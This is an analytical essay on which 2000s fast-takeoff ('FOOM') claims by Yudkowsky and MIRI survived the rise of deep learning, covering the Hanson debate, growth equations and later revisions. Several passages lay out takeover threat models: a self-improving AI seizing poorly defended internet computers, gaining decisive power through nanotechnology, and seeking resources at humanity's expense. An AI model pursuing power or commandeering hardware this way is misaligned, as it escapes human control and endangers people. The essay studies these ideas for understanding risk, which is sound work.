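# Which fast-takeover claims of the 2000s were revised or dropped after deep learning, and which were kept

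## What did the fast-takeover picture of the 2000s claim?

A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "FOOM" (after the sound of an explosion), is a rise in an AI system's ability from about human level to far above it within hours, days or weeks. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, expected AI to arrive this way. They thought a few programmers would write a program that could improve its own code, and that it would soon be powerful enough to take control of the world, for good or ill. Capable AI instead came from deep learning, a technique companies used from about 2012 to build larger and larger neural networks, whose abilities grew over years. People who work on AI safety still argue about which parts of the older picture depended on a self-rewriting program and so no longer hold.

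Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, counts economic and military ability along with scientific ability. Alignment means that an AI has the goals and restraints its makers intended. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky's term was "Friendly AI", capitalized to distinguish it from ordinary friendliness.

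In ordinary programming, a person writes the steps. A payroll program multiplies hours by wages because somebody typed that line, and anyone who reads code can find the line and change it. In deep learning, engineers write a fairly short program that sets up a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. The training program feeds in an example, such as a sentence with its last word missing, measures how far the output was from the right word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can write a decent paragraph, although nobody has written down the steps for doing so. The engineers understand the training program but can't tell from reading the weights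 what the network has learned, which is why people call such networks opaque.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute in 2000, is a self-taught theorist who never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Nate Soares, the other main proponent, joined in the 2010s and later became MIRI's president. Their critics include Robin Hanson, an economist who argued with Yudkowsky from the start; Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback; Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind; and Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*.

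### From Good's argument to the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good gave the central argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

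That passage gives no rate for the explosion, and it does not specify who builds the machine or how it works. The explosion also depends on each round of redesign yielding enough for the next. If improvements became harder to find faster than the machines became better at finding them, the gains would shrink with each round. Even if they did not, progress might still be slow. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*, a reference page from the online community that Yudkowsky founded, describes a hard takeoff as a stronger version of the idea, in which the feedback produces a dramatic leap very quickly.

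In a mailing-list message of November 1999, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", which understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, stopping only when it ran out of hardware or became able to invent nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things from individual molecules and atoms. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) assumed that a seed AI would be the route to smarter-than-human intelligence. In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the effort of building one would go to general intelligence, 10% to self-improvement and 10% to making it Friendly.

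Longer statements came over the following years. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explains at near-book length how a benevolent AI might function, using a theory of intelligence from a companion text, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the design in more detail. In 2006, Yudkowsky drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, and in 2008 he defended the picture against Hanson on a blog. He later wrote on his website that readers should treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happened to share his name, so a claim that appears only in the 2001 text should count for less than one he repeated in 2006 or 2008.

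### The claims, taken apart

These texts combine several claims into one story, but some of the claims could be false while others are true. For example, a large company could set off an intelligence explosion with a network nobody understands, and an AI with bad goals is dangerous even if it took twenty years to build.

1. Self-improvement drives the rise. In 2002 Yudkowsky separated weak self-improvement from strong. Evolution worked on hominid genes, and later human brains worked on a growing stock of knowledge. In both cases the stock fed on itself while whatever was doing the improving stayed roughly constant. In a seed AI, each improvement would also make the improver better. Whether that leads to an explosion depends on whether climbing one rung of the ladder brings enough new improvements into view to reach the next. He compared it to a row of dominoes, where the spacing decides whether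 one falls or all of them do.

He did not expect the loop to run from the start. An early seed AI would do about as much as an optimizing compiler, a tool that makes a program run faster without changing what it does. The AI would then take over parts of the work during a long stretch in which human programmers still led. Progress could continue without them only after some unknown point. By 2008 he expected the real takeoff to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He thought an AI could also gain power in other ways, such as by seizing poorly defended computers across the internet, but he considered self-improvement the sharpest break with the past.

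2. The rise takes hours to weeks. The figure comes from a table in *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky set a futurist's cautious assumptions beside a safety engineer's. A cautious futurist allows months or years for AI to pass the human level. A cautious designer of Friendly AI assumes "weeks or hours to superintelligence". He explained the difference with a toll bridge: when you forecast revenue, caution means assuming half the expected traffic, and when you build the bridge it means assuming ten times the traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. So the number in the table is a safety margin. A few pages later, though, he wrote that he thought an ultrarapid takeoff was also the most likely scenario.

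A year later, Yudkowsky was less sure, and said he had "no idea how fast progress will occur" once self-improvement became open-ended. In 2006 he again judged sharp jumps in intelligence likely. In 2008 he predicted a hard takeoff but declined to calculate its course, because he thought a process that feeds on itself should either die out or accelerate rapidly, and would hardly ever proceed at a human pace. Across these texts, he fairly consistently expected a sudden jump, but he did not consistently expect it to take only hours.

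3. A small team starts it. Yudkowsky assumed this more than he argued for it, but his 2008 posts do supply a reason. He thought that computer hardware had run far ahead of AI theory, so that the world already owned very fast machines it did not know how to use for thinking. If understanding is the missing ingredient, a few people who have it do not need a giant corporation behind them. He suspected that a midsize computer cluster with the right design could do high-grade thinking much faster than a human. (In 2002 he had given hardware more weight, and put the raw computing power of a human brain enormously above that of any existing supercomputer.) It also followed that one competent group could settle the matter for everyone, if it got Friendly AI right before anyone else built something worse. The institute hoped to be that group.

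4. The design is compact, and its makers understand it. Yudkowsky divided a mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A sensory modality is a built-in sense such as vision, and he wanted to give the AI one for program code. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, listed the first things a team would have to achieve. The parts must work in isolation, and then they must work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, every step of which the team had figured out beforehand.

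Yudkowsky's design was compact in the sense that programmers could build it part by part and know what each part was for. He still expected even a primitive mind to need a great deal of machinery, and he blamed AI's past failures on the search for one simple principle of intelligence, which he called physics envy. He pointed to the 750 megabytes of human DNA as a rough measure of what might be enough.

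Yudkowsky thought little of neural networks as a route to general intelligence. In 2002 he classed them with other stand-alone tools that people can train on many problems but that do not together make a mind, and in a 2006 chapter he likened the early faith in them to alchemy. In the same chapter he warned about researchers who pile up working algorithms, never grasp how the combined system works, and trust it to be friendly anyway. So he did consider that people might build AI without understanding it, but he saw this as a path to catastrophe. This claim was partly a forecast and partly advice, and the two are easy to confuse.

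5. The human range is narrow. Everyday talk puts the village idiot at one end of the scale of intelligence and Einstein at the other. In *My Childhood Role Model* Yudkowsky redrew the scale with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all bunched near the left, and the line running on to the right. His argument in the 2006 chapter was biological. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently. Then only one individual in 1,024 has the complete working adaptation, and the rest have useless fragments. Complex machinery must therefore be universal within a species, and the gap between a dunce and a genius must come from small adjustments to equipment they share.

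Yudkowsky had already explained in 2002 what this meant for AI. He argued that evolution had not hit a ceiling at *Homo sapiens*, and that humans are simply the first animals clever enough to wonder whether it had. For AI to reach human level and stay there, every route to further progress would have to close at exactly that point, which he called too much of a coincidence. He thought AI could remain well below or well above human level, but not at it. The genetic argument is a good reason to think that human minds share a design, but by itself it doesn't show how much work it takes to move a machine from the bottom of the human range to the top.

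6. The first system gains a decisive strategic advantage, the later name for a lead large enough to let one actor take control of the world. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the first self-modifying AI above human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The reasoning goes through nanotechnology. A superintelligence works out how to build with molecules, no longer needs human factories or human cooperation, and does so before anyone else has a comparable system. A designer therefore cannot count on an AI's having to bargain with people in order to survive, or on somebody's being able to pull the plug when the first version goes wrong. The builders have to avoid every unrecoverable mistake on the first attempt.

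In 2006, Yudkowsky drew a parallel with human evolution, in which humans gained the key abilities slightly earlier than their close cousins, chimpanzees, and ended up with all the technology. He added that possessing such power is different from abusing it. A Friendly AI might use it to see humanity safely through the change, or not use it at all. The claim that the leader would gain such power depends on speed more than any of the other claims, since rivals with several years to react could copy the leader or build their own systems.

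7. An AI's goals are independent of its intelligence, and most goals favour seeking power. Yudkowsky argued for the independence from the sheer number of possible minds. On a map of them, all of humanity fits in a tiny circle, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Knowing that a machine is clever tells you what it can do and leaves open what it will want. He called the opposite mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake: a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. Nor does the ability to rewrite its own goals give an AI a motive to do so. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die.

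An AI would tend to seek power because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) contains an early version of what became the stock example. An AI sets out to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, and converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. Yudkowsky attributed the example to an imaginary sceptic, and answered that an AI which fully understood why people find the outcome horrible might avoid it. By 2006 he was making the sceptic's point himself, arguing that an AI need not hate people to have another use for their atoms. Later writers call the independence of goals from intelligence the orthogonality thesis, and the tendency to seek power instrumental convergence.

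### The debate with Robin Hanson

Hanson, of George Mason University, disputed this picture in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, which included guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) and added a transcript of their second debate, held in person in 2011.

Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work, then offered a real case that came close. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could form such a set of tools, and his team went on to give the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with early versions of hypertext and video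 conferencing. Despite these seemingly ideal conditions, the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A small team with a few great ideas should therefore not expect to outpace the rest of the world. He also thought that information leaks and shared standards now keep any one competitor from getting far ahead, as had happened with farming and industry.

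Lumpy design, one item on Hanson's list of what makes a winner's lead large, is central to the disagreement. The more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, the further ahead of the rest the best competitor will be. Yudkowsky's small team makes sense if intelligence is lumpy in this way, which Hanson doubted. Yudkowsky accepted the list and proposed adding "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He used this, together with the advantage earlier wins give in later rounds, to explain why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term, and that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than a team of people with good tools.

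## Why was self-improvement expected to take hours or days?

Hanson's doubts led Yudkowsky to explain much more fully why a self-improving AI would be fast. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post from 1 December 2008, he defined "fast" as "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By the end of that time, the AI would be able to quickly invent what would take humans decades. This timescale matches the one in his 2001 table, but he now gave it as a forecast rather than a safety margin.

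Yudkowsky did not hold firmly to this timescale. On 9 December he wrote that if an AI took off at all, it would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. Two days later he said his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible halfway through, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unprecedented. A much later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, gives the usual range as "days, weeks, maybe months".

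### How the AI would improve the improver

Evolution built the brain, brains came up with science, science produced a theory of gravity, and engineers used the theory to build bridges. Yudkowsky sorted such chains of causes into five levels: the process that designs the mind, the mind's own machinery, its methods of discovery, its knowledge, and the practical problem at the end. People have improved the last three enormously, but they still have the brains that evolution gave them.

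A sufficiently advanced AI could work in the same way for a while. If somebody asked it for a chess program, it would use what it knew to write one, and its own machinery would stay as it was. Yudkowsky then imagined asking it for a better way of storing and retrieving memories than some algorithm X. If the AI uses X for its own memory, it can install the replacement in itself. By solving an ordinary programming problem, the AI has then changed itself, and it starts the next problem with a better memory.

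Yudkowsky compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, while an owner who buys more bonds with it earns compound interest. Human history already has some compounding of this kind, since farming feeds more inventors and computers help engineers design computers, and some readers told him that humanity was therefore already improving itself. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of his posts from that week, proposes a way to test that claim, which is to estimate how much the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, or speed up if they were given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't answer, since he didn't work at Intel.

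He thought a program could rewrite itself without setting off runaway improvement. An optimizing compiler can compile its own code, run perhaps 50% faster, and never improve again. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules. It made some useful changes, which led to a few more, and then it stopped improving.

### The threshold

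Yudkowsky borrowed a number from nuclear physics, k, to explain why self-improvement might stall or explode. Here, k is the size of the further gain that each gain makes possible. If k is 0.9, a first improvement worth 1 leads to another worth 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, and the total never exceeds 10. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth gain alone is more than a hundred times the first, and the total has no limit. A small increase in k from just below 1 to just above it therefore turns a stall into an explosion, even though the underlying process is the same.

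*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes at length the startup of the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team stacked uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. They used neutron-absorbing rods to hold the reaction down, then pulled one rod out in steps. At each step the neutron level rose and then steadied. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until the team shut the reactor down. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, called k, was 1.0006.

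Fermi could safely wait 28 minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of the fragments left when uranium atoms split. The pile could not grow without these late neutrons, so they limited how fast it grew. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to the same 1.0006, each round would have been much quicker, and the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

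In a footnote, Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He used the chain reaction as a simple starting point for describing three possible futures. If k is well below 1, AI research fizzles. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy, which might double in anywhere from a month to a year, and people have some chance to react. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, there is an intelligence explosion. In this last case, he said, the AI can reinvest its gains without first building new chip factories.

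### The growth equation

Models of an intelligence explosion often put the same idea into an equation:

dI/dt = c · I^p

In the equation dI/dt = cI^p, I is the AI's ability and dI/dt is its rate of increase. The constant c sets the overall pace, and the exponent p describes how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If p is below 1, doubling the AI's ability speeds up research by less than double, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is exactly 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, like savings at a fixed interest rate. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the intervals shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total, at which point the equation gives an infinite value.

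Take c = 1, measure time in years, and start with an ability of 1. The AI then reaches each level at the following times:

| Ability | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 years | 0.69 years | 0.5 years |
| 4 | 2.00 years | 1.39 years | 0.75 years |
| 8 | 3.66 years | 2.08 years | 0.875 years |
| no limit | never | never | 1 year |

With p = 2, the first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. The tenth takes less than nine hours. The first eleven months would bring a twelvefold rise, and the rest of the growth would happen in the last month.

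In the table, when p = 2, the whole process takes a day if c = 365 and a century if c = 0.01. A large p makes growth accelerate, but anyone who predicts hours needs a separate reason to think that c is large. Yudkowsky did not try to estimate either number. He thought that real progress would come in jumps and bottlenecks, and that a feedback loop would magnify these irregularities, so he kept to the qualitative forecast.

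### The soft-takeoff keyhole

Yudkowsky argued that a soft takeoff, one lasting years or decades, would require an improbable coincidence. He drew on the two histories he had contrasted with a seed AI in 2002, natural selection and human progress. In both, the thing doing the improving hardly changed. Under natural selection, brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. For example, getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human knowledge and technology then grew exponentially or faster.

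If the AI making the improvements also gets better at making them, either its gains soon stop leading to further gains, or each gain leads to a larger one. Progress would continue at a pace people find comfortable only if improvements got harder to find at the same rate as the AI got better at finding them. Yudkowsky called this the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought that history up to then almost ruled it out. He had made a version of the argument ten years earlier. In a September 1998 mailing-list message to Hanson, he wrote that a seed AI would advance by "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because at any point progress is either easy or very hard.

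The keyhole is much wider in the growth equation than it looks when the only choices are k below 1 and k above 1. With p = 0.5, the AI is eight times as able after less than four years and continues to improve. An exponent slightly above 1 need not bring a sudden jump either, since with p = 1.1 and everything else as in the table, the curve goes vertical after ten years instead of one. A gradual rise is therefore compatible with many values of p and c, and the keyhole argument works only if there is an independent reason to expect growth on a much shorter timescale than the human one.

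Yudkowsky offered such a reason on 9 December. A processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10^15 steps in a week and more than 10^18 in a century. The gap between those durations is small on a scale that runs from the shortest time in physics to the age of the universe. He argued that an AI's takeoff would therefore probably last less than a week or more than a century, and that an AI on the slower path would lose to one on the faster path. He called this "a pretty naive version" of the case. It is naive because it treats the duration as a random draw from all those that physics allows, although people build the first self-improving AI, run its tests and buy its chips, so the process starts at a human pace.

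He also listed outcomes that would embarrass him. In the first, programmers who only partly understand their AI push it smoothly to average human ability, although it cannot improve itself. He thought this less likely than an AI improving itself to that level, and said it would count against him to some degree. In the second, the programmers keep going until the AI is mildly superhuman, and there is still no intelligence explosion. He wrote that this should not happen at all. Researchers later pushed neural networks through much of the human range over several years, which is closer to the first outcome than to the route he favoured.

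### Reasons to expect short cycles

Much of the case for fast self-improvement rested on the difference in speed between neurons and transistors. A neuron fires perhaps 100 to 200 times a second. Neuroscientists infer that anything the brain does in real time, such as recognizing a face, must take fewer than about 100 sequential steps, with a vast number of operations running in parallel. Yudkowsky suspected that much of this parallel work only makes up for the slowness of neurons, and that a good design on fast chips would need far less of it. He thought it physically possible to run a brain at a million times its present speed. At that rate, a year of thinking would take about half a minute, and about 19,000 years of thinking would fit into a week.

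A large speed-up of this kind would shorten human research time to days. But neural networks run on very large numbers of chips built for parallel arithmetic, so the clock rate of one processor is a poor guide to their speed. A researcher who thinks faster may also still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

Yudkowsky's second reason concerned programming. People have a visual cortex, a large part of the brain devoted to sight, but nothing similar for code. In *Hard Takeoff*, his post of 2 December, he compared a human programmer to a person with no visual cortex who tries to paint a picture pixel by pixel. He wanted to give the seed AI a sense for code, which he had earlier named a "codic cortex". With it, the AI would find its own source code much easier to work with than its programmers did. The comparison is a plausible reason to expect AI to become very good at programming. It is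 a weaker reason to expect AI to understand itself, because a network's abilities lie in its weights, and skill at reading code does not make the weights readable.

The third reason was that an AI might quickly expand onto existing hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it already had in mind. It could take over every poorly defended computer on the internet, or find paid work and rent computers. Even if it used 10,000 times as much computing power so badly that it worked only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and each later improvement to its code would run on all the added machines. He noted that human ancestors needed about five million years to grow brains five times as large, whereas an AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

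### Diminishing returns

Hanson had raised the main objection in the 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky, before the blog debate began. He accepted that smarter creatures are better at carrying out any given improvement. But he argued that they also try the easy, valuable improvements first, so as they get smarter, the remaining improvements get harder. He added that easy, valuable improvements are rare to begin with.

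Ten years later Hanson criticized the mathematics, arguing that anyone can get growth that runs to infinity by modeling only two things that speed each other up. In a real economy dozens of factors speed one another up, but the result is usually still only exponential growth because other effects hold it back. If there were twenty deep insights, each of which doubled an AI's effectiveness and so let it find the next, the AI would end up about a million times as effective. Hanson considered even that nowhere near enough for the scenario, and asked what evidence there was for so many insights in such close succession.

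Yudkowsky later put the case against fast self-improvement more sharply than most of his critics had. On many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance requires several times as much computing as the step before, so returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work then gets back about 6.91 units. If it adds those to its next attempt, it still gets back about 6.91. In such a world, people could build an artificial version of the mathematician John von Neumann and find that its work was worth less than the electricity needed to run it.

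Yudkowsky answered that evolution had shown no sign of diminishing returns on the way up to the human brain. That is some evidence against the logarithmic case, because if each gain in intelligence were so much harder than the last, evolution should have slowed drastically long before it produced humans. But this evidence comes from a blind search through genes, and it stops at human level. Yudkowsky acknowledged that design by an intelligence might face diminishing returns where blind evolution had enjoyed increasing ones, a possibility he considered small but could not rule out.

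*Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 LessWrong essay, describes the returns that would make self-improvement accelerate. It ranks all possible improvements from best value to worst and divides them into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the AI's software. If an AI that is twice as good works twice as fast, the doubling time stays constant when each tier takes twice as much work as the one before. Growth slows down if each tier takes more than twice as much work and speeds up if it takes less. The essay also points to bottlenecks. A programmer who spends 5% of the day looking through code gains only about 5% from a tool that makes looking instantaneous. Similarly, a mind with many parts of similar importance gets much faster only after nearly all of them improve.

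The same essay estimates that an AI as capable as the whole field of AI research in 2080 would need more than fifty years to double its own quality. That result mostly follows from measuring quality in years of human research. After eighty years of research, the software has a quality of 80, and an AI working at the field's pace adds one point a year. The tiers are more useful than the estimate because they turn a dispute about intelligence explosions into something researchers can try to measure.

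Exponential growth by itself also falls well short of what Yudkowsky predicted. In a blog post, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but makes nobody suddenly rich. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold rise, without fundamentally changing human existence.

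### How long one cycle takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if the AI used each tiny gain the instant it was made. In practice, the AI has to finish an improvement before it can use it. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the consequences in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He called the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time, the same quantity that accounted for the difference between Fermi's two minutes and a tenth of a second.

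If there is a shortest possible cycle, only a finite number of cycles fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so ability at the end of the year is finite, however large those amounts are. Ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the AI completes infinitely many cycles in that time, so the cycle lengths must have a finite sum. Lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have a sum that grows without limit, but if each cycle is half as long as the one before, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, the total is 2. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, used this halving pattern in 1985. If computers do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes four years.

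Few people thought ability would become infinite, and Ord does not suggest they did. His result matters because the infinite slope was what made the last stretch of the curve so sudden. Suppose that, in the example with p = 2, the AI improves only when a training run ends, once every four weeks. In the continuous version, ability passes every limit at the end of the first year. In the stepped version, it has risen about sevenfold by then, about 280-fold after seventeen runs, and more than three-million-fold after nineteen. That is still extremely fast, but it depends on single runs that multiply ability by several hundred, and the people in charge have four weeks between results.

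A three-day takeoff would be over before the first four-week run was an eighth complete. If each run doubles the AI's ability, a thousandfold rise takes ten runs, or forty weeks. To fit those ten runs into one day, the AI would have to cut each from 672 hours to an average of 2.4 hours, a factor of 280.

It might do this gradually. If each run took half as long as the one before, the entire series would last eight weeks, and everything after the fifth run would fit into the last 42 hours. So a burst lasting hours is possible at the end of a longer process, if the AI can keep halving its training time. The eleventh run would have to take less than forty minutes. Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can shrink towards zero. He estimates that each cycle of improving a model's main training takes months, and that each cycle of replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades.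 Some cycles take seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software that feeds it tasks and tools. But that software is a small part of what makes an AI capable, and he expects those gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

A seed AI was supposed to edit code that it could read, test the change and run the new version, perhaps within minutes. The forecast of hours therefore depended partly on this design, and it does not carry over to a network that improves mainly when somebody trains a successor. Ord does not take comfort from this, because if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

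### Routes that do not depend on rewriting

In Yudkowsky's view, a jump was possible even if cycles of self-improvement were slow. In *Hard Takeoff*, he called self-improvement "nowhere near" the only factor. An AI could also become more powerful by seizing more computers, without changing its design. He also thought there might be a threshold in general intelligence itself, and saw the difference between humans and chimpanzees as slight evidence for one. A week later he wrote that any one of several such reasons could produce a hard takeoff even if the others failed.

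More hardware can help a trained network immediately, because its owners can run more copies without retraining it. The size of the gain depends on how much hardware is idle. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that an AI already using a huge share of the available machines could not take off merely by adding more, and the companies that train the largest networks already run them on enormous clusters. A network could also cross a capability threshold in one ordinary training run, without a fast self-improvement loop, and the jump would then appear between one model and the next.

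## What did its proponents say about self-improvement once deep learning worked?

In 2008 Yudkowsky had allowed that an AI might leap ahead without rewriting itself, and in 2017 he thought he had seen something close to it. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go without studying human games and passed the best human players after three days of practice against itself. In his essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (MIRI, October 2017), Yudkowsky treats the program as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson.

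AlphaGo Zero uses a single network to propose moves and judge positions, while earlier versions of AlphaGo used a separate network for each. During practice, the program uses the network's guesses to explore many continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network is more likely to guess the better move first. The next games use this stronger network, so the search finds even better moves.

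DeepMind's Go network improves through a fast feedback loop that differs from the one Yudkowsky described in 2008. The network gets better at Go and at producing its own practice material, but not at designing networks. The training procedure, which DeepMind's engineers wrote, is the same on the third day as on the first.

Hanson had put a lot of weight on the knowledge that a whole society accumulates, and Go players had been accumulating theirs for centuries. DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero without any of it and got a stronger program. Hanson had also expected that fitting AI to any one field would take components from many companies, which should stop a single lab from pulling far ahead. AlphaGo Zero came from one lab and was simpler than its predecessors. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far above human level. Yudkowsky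 admitted that he had lost money betting against progress that fast. He wrote that most of his case in 2008 had been about self-improvement, but that Go showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

AlphaGo Zero's progress resembled FOOM mostly in its speed. Yudkowsky had expected FOOM to end with an AI that could quickly invent what would take humans decades, whereas AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. DeepMind's researchers also spent those two years improving the design themselves, and the three days were a single training run.

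Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of training, because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games without touching the outside world, and every game has a clear result. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that people had the same closed game to learn from and still needed centuries. He added that if Hanson's side now wanted to say that the real world contains lessons no AI could absorb that fast, they should write the assumption down, because the world would end if it was false. That's a fair request, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false. A program that has to wait for laboratory results learns more slowly than one that can play a game in seconds.

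Hanson had already answered a similar claim about earlier progress in Go. He accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a big advance in one product, but he still thought such advances were rare. AlphaGo Zero is evidence against his view that good performance needs a lot of human knowledge and parts from many suppliers, at least in a field as tidy as Go, but it is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion.

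### "Interesting human+ levels"

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions from a group of mostly anonymous invitees, and the edited transcript appeared as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One of them asked how likely a hard takeoff was. The questioner said that systems like GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, seemed to be getting close to AGI, but couldn't see how anyone would easily get them to improve themselves very quickly.

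Yudkowsky answered that events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued to Hanson. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a design needs before it starts to generalize, and by how quickly such systems improve with more computing power. The "flip side", he said, was that somebody might scale a system up to "interesting human+ levels" without recursive self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had once thought necessary. The world might then spend a while with AGI that was not yet superintelligent before any FOOM started, though he wasn't sure this would help.

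This is a real change of forecast, because in 2008 he had said that a mildly superhuman AI with no intelligence explosion should not happen at all. In 2021, he found a pause at roughly that level more plausible than he used to. He could expect the pause and still keep the keyhole argument, which was about a process that improves itself, because a system that people scale up from outside is not yet doing that. But the argument would then no longer imply how soon after human-level AI the explosion should come.

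In other answers in the discussion, Yudkowsky described an AI that becomes dangerous without having to rewrite itself, because people compete to make it stronger. This competition replaced self-improvement in his argument. He pictured a system that its builders could make more capable by adding computing power, and a long period in which running it at full power would kill everyone. Intelligence agencies would steal the code, or other companies would catch up within a couple of years. Even if the first few groups held back, a later one would run the system at full power.

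He still believed in an intelligence explosion. An AGI significantly beyond humans in all respects "would obviously tend to FOOM", he said, and he suspected that he would do so himself if he could back up, copy and edit his own mind. When a participant doubted this, he allowed that a system might not if it was brilliant at designing proteins and nanotechnology, worse than a person at psychological manipulation, and trained well enough that it did not want to improve itself further. But he doubted that an AI could be well above human level at everything and still be unable to find many potential improvements in its own code.

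Another participant suggested that those improvements might be marginal, since existing learning methods could already be close to the best possible. This is the old question of diminishing returns. An AI might find many ways to improve its code and still gain very little from all of them, particularly if most of its ability lies in its weights.

### Ngo's charge

That same month, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about the old writings in a long typed conversation. Ngo complained that the writings relied too much on one very powerful abstraction, optimization applied to itself, and paid too little attention to how messy such abstractions become in the real world. He thought Christiano had made a strong case that AI would advance substantially before any takeoff driven by self-improvement. Yudkowsky said that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and the whole deep learning revolution had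 changed his mind about this a lot, but he didn't remember Christiano changing it at all.

He agreed that he had made a mistake, but not that messiness was the cause. He said he had made "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter". He compared this to a company that prepares for the exciting challenge of serving a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The company may have been right about what a million users would do to its servers. Similarly, he said, he had concentrated on the most interesting way for AI to become powerful, which was also his best reply to Hanson, and had missed the duller possibility that somebody would put 10,000 chips on a problem and get results.

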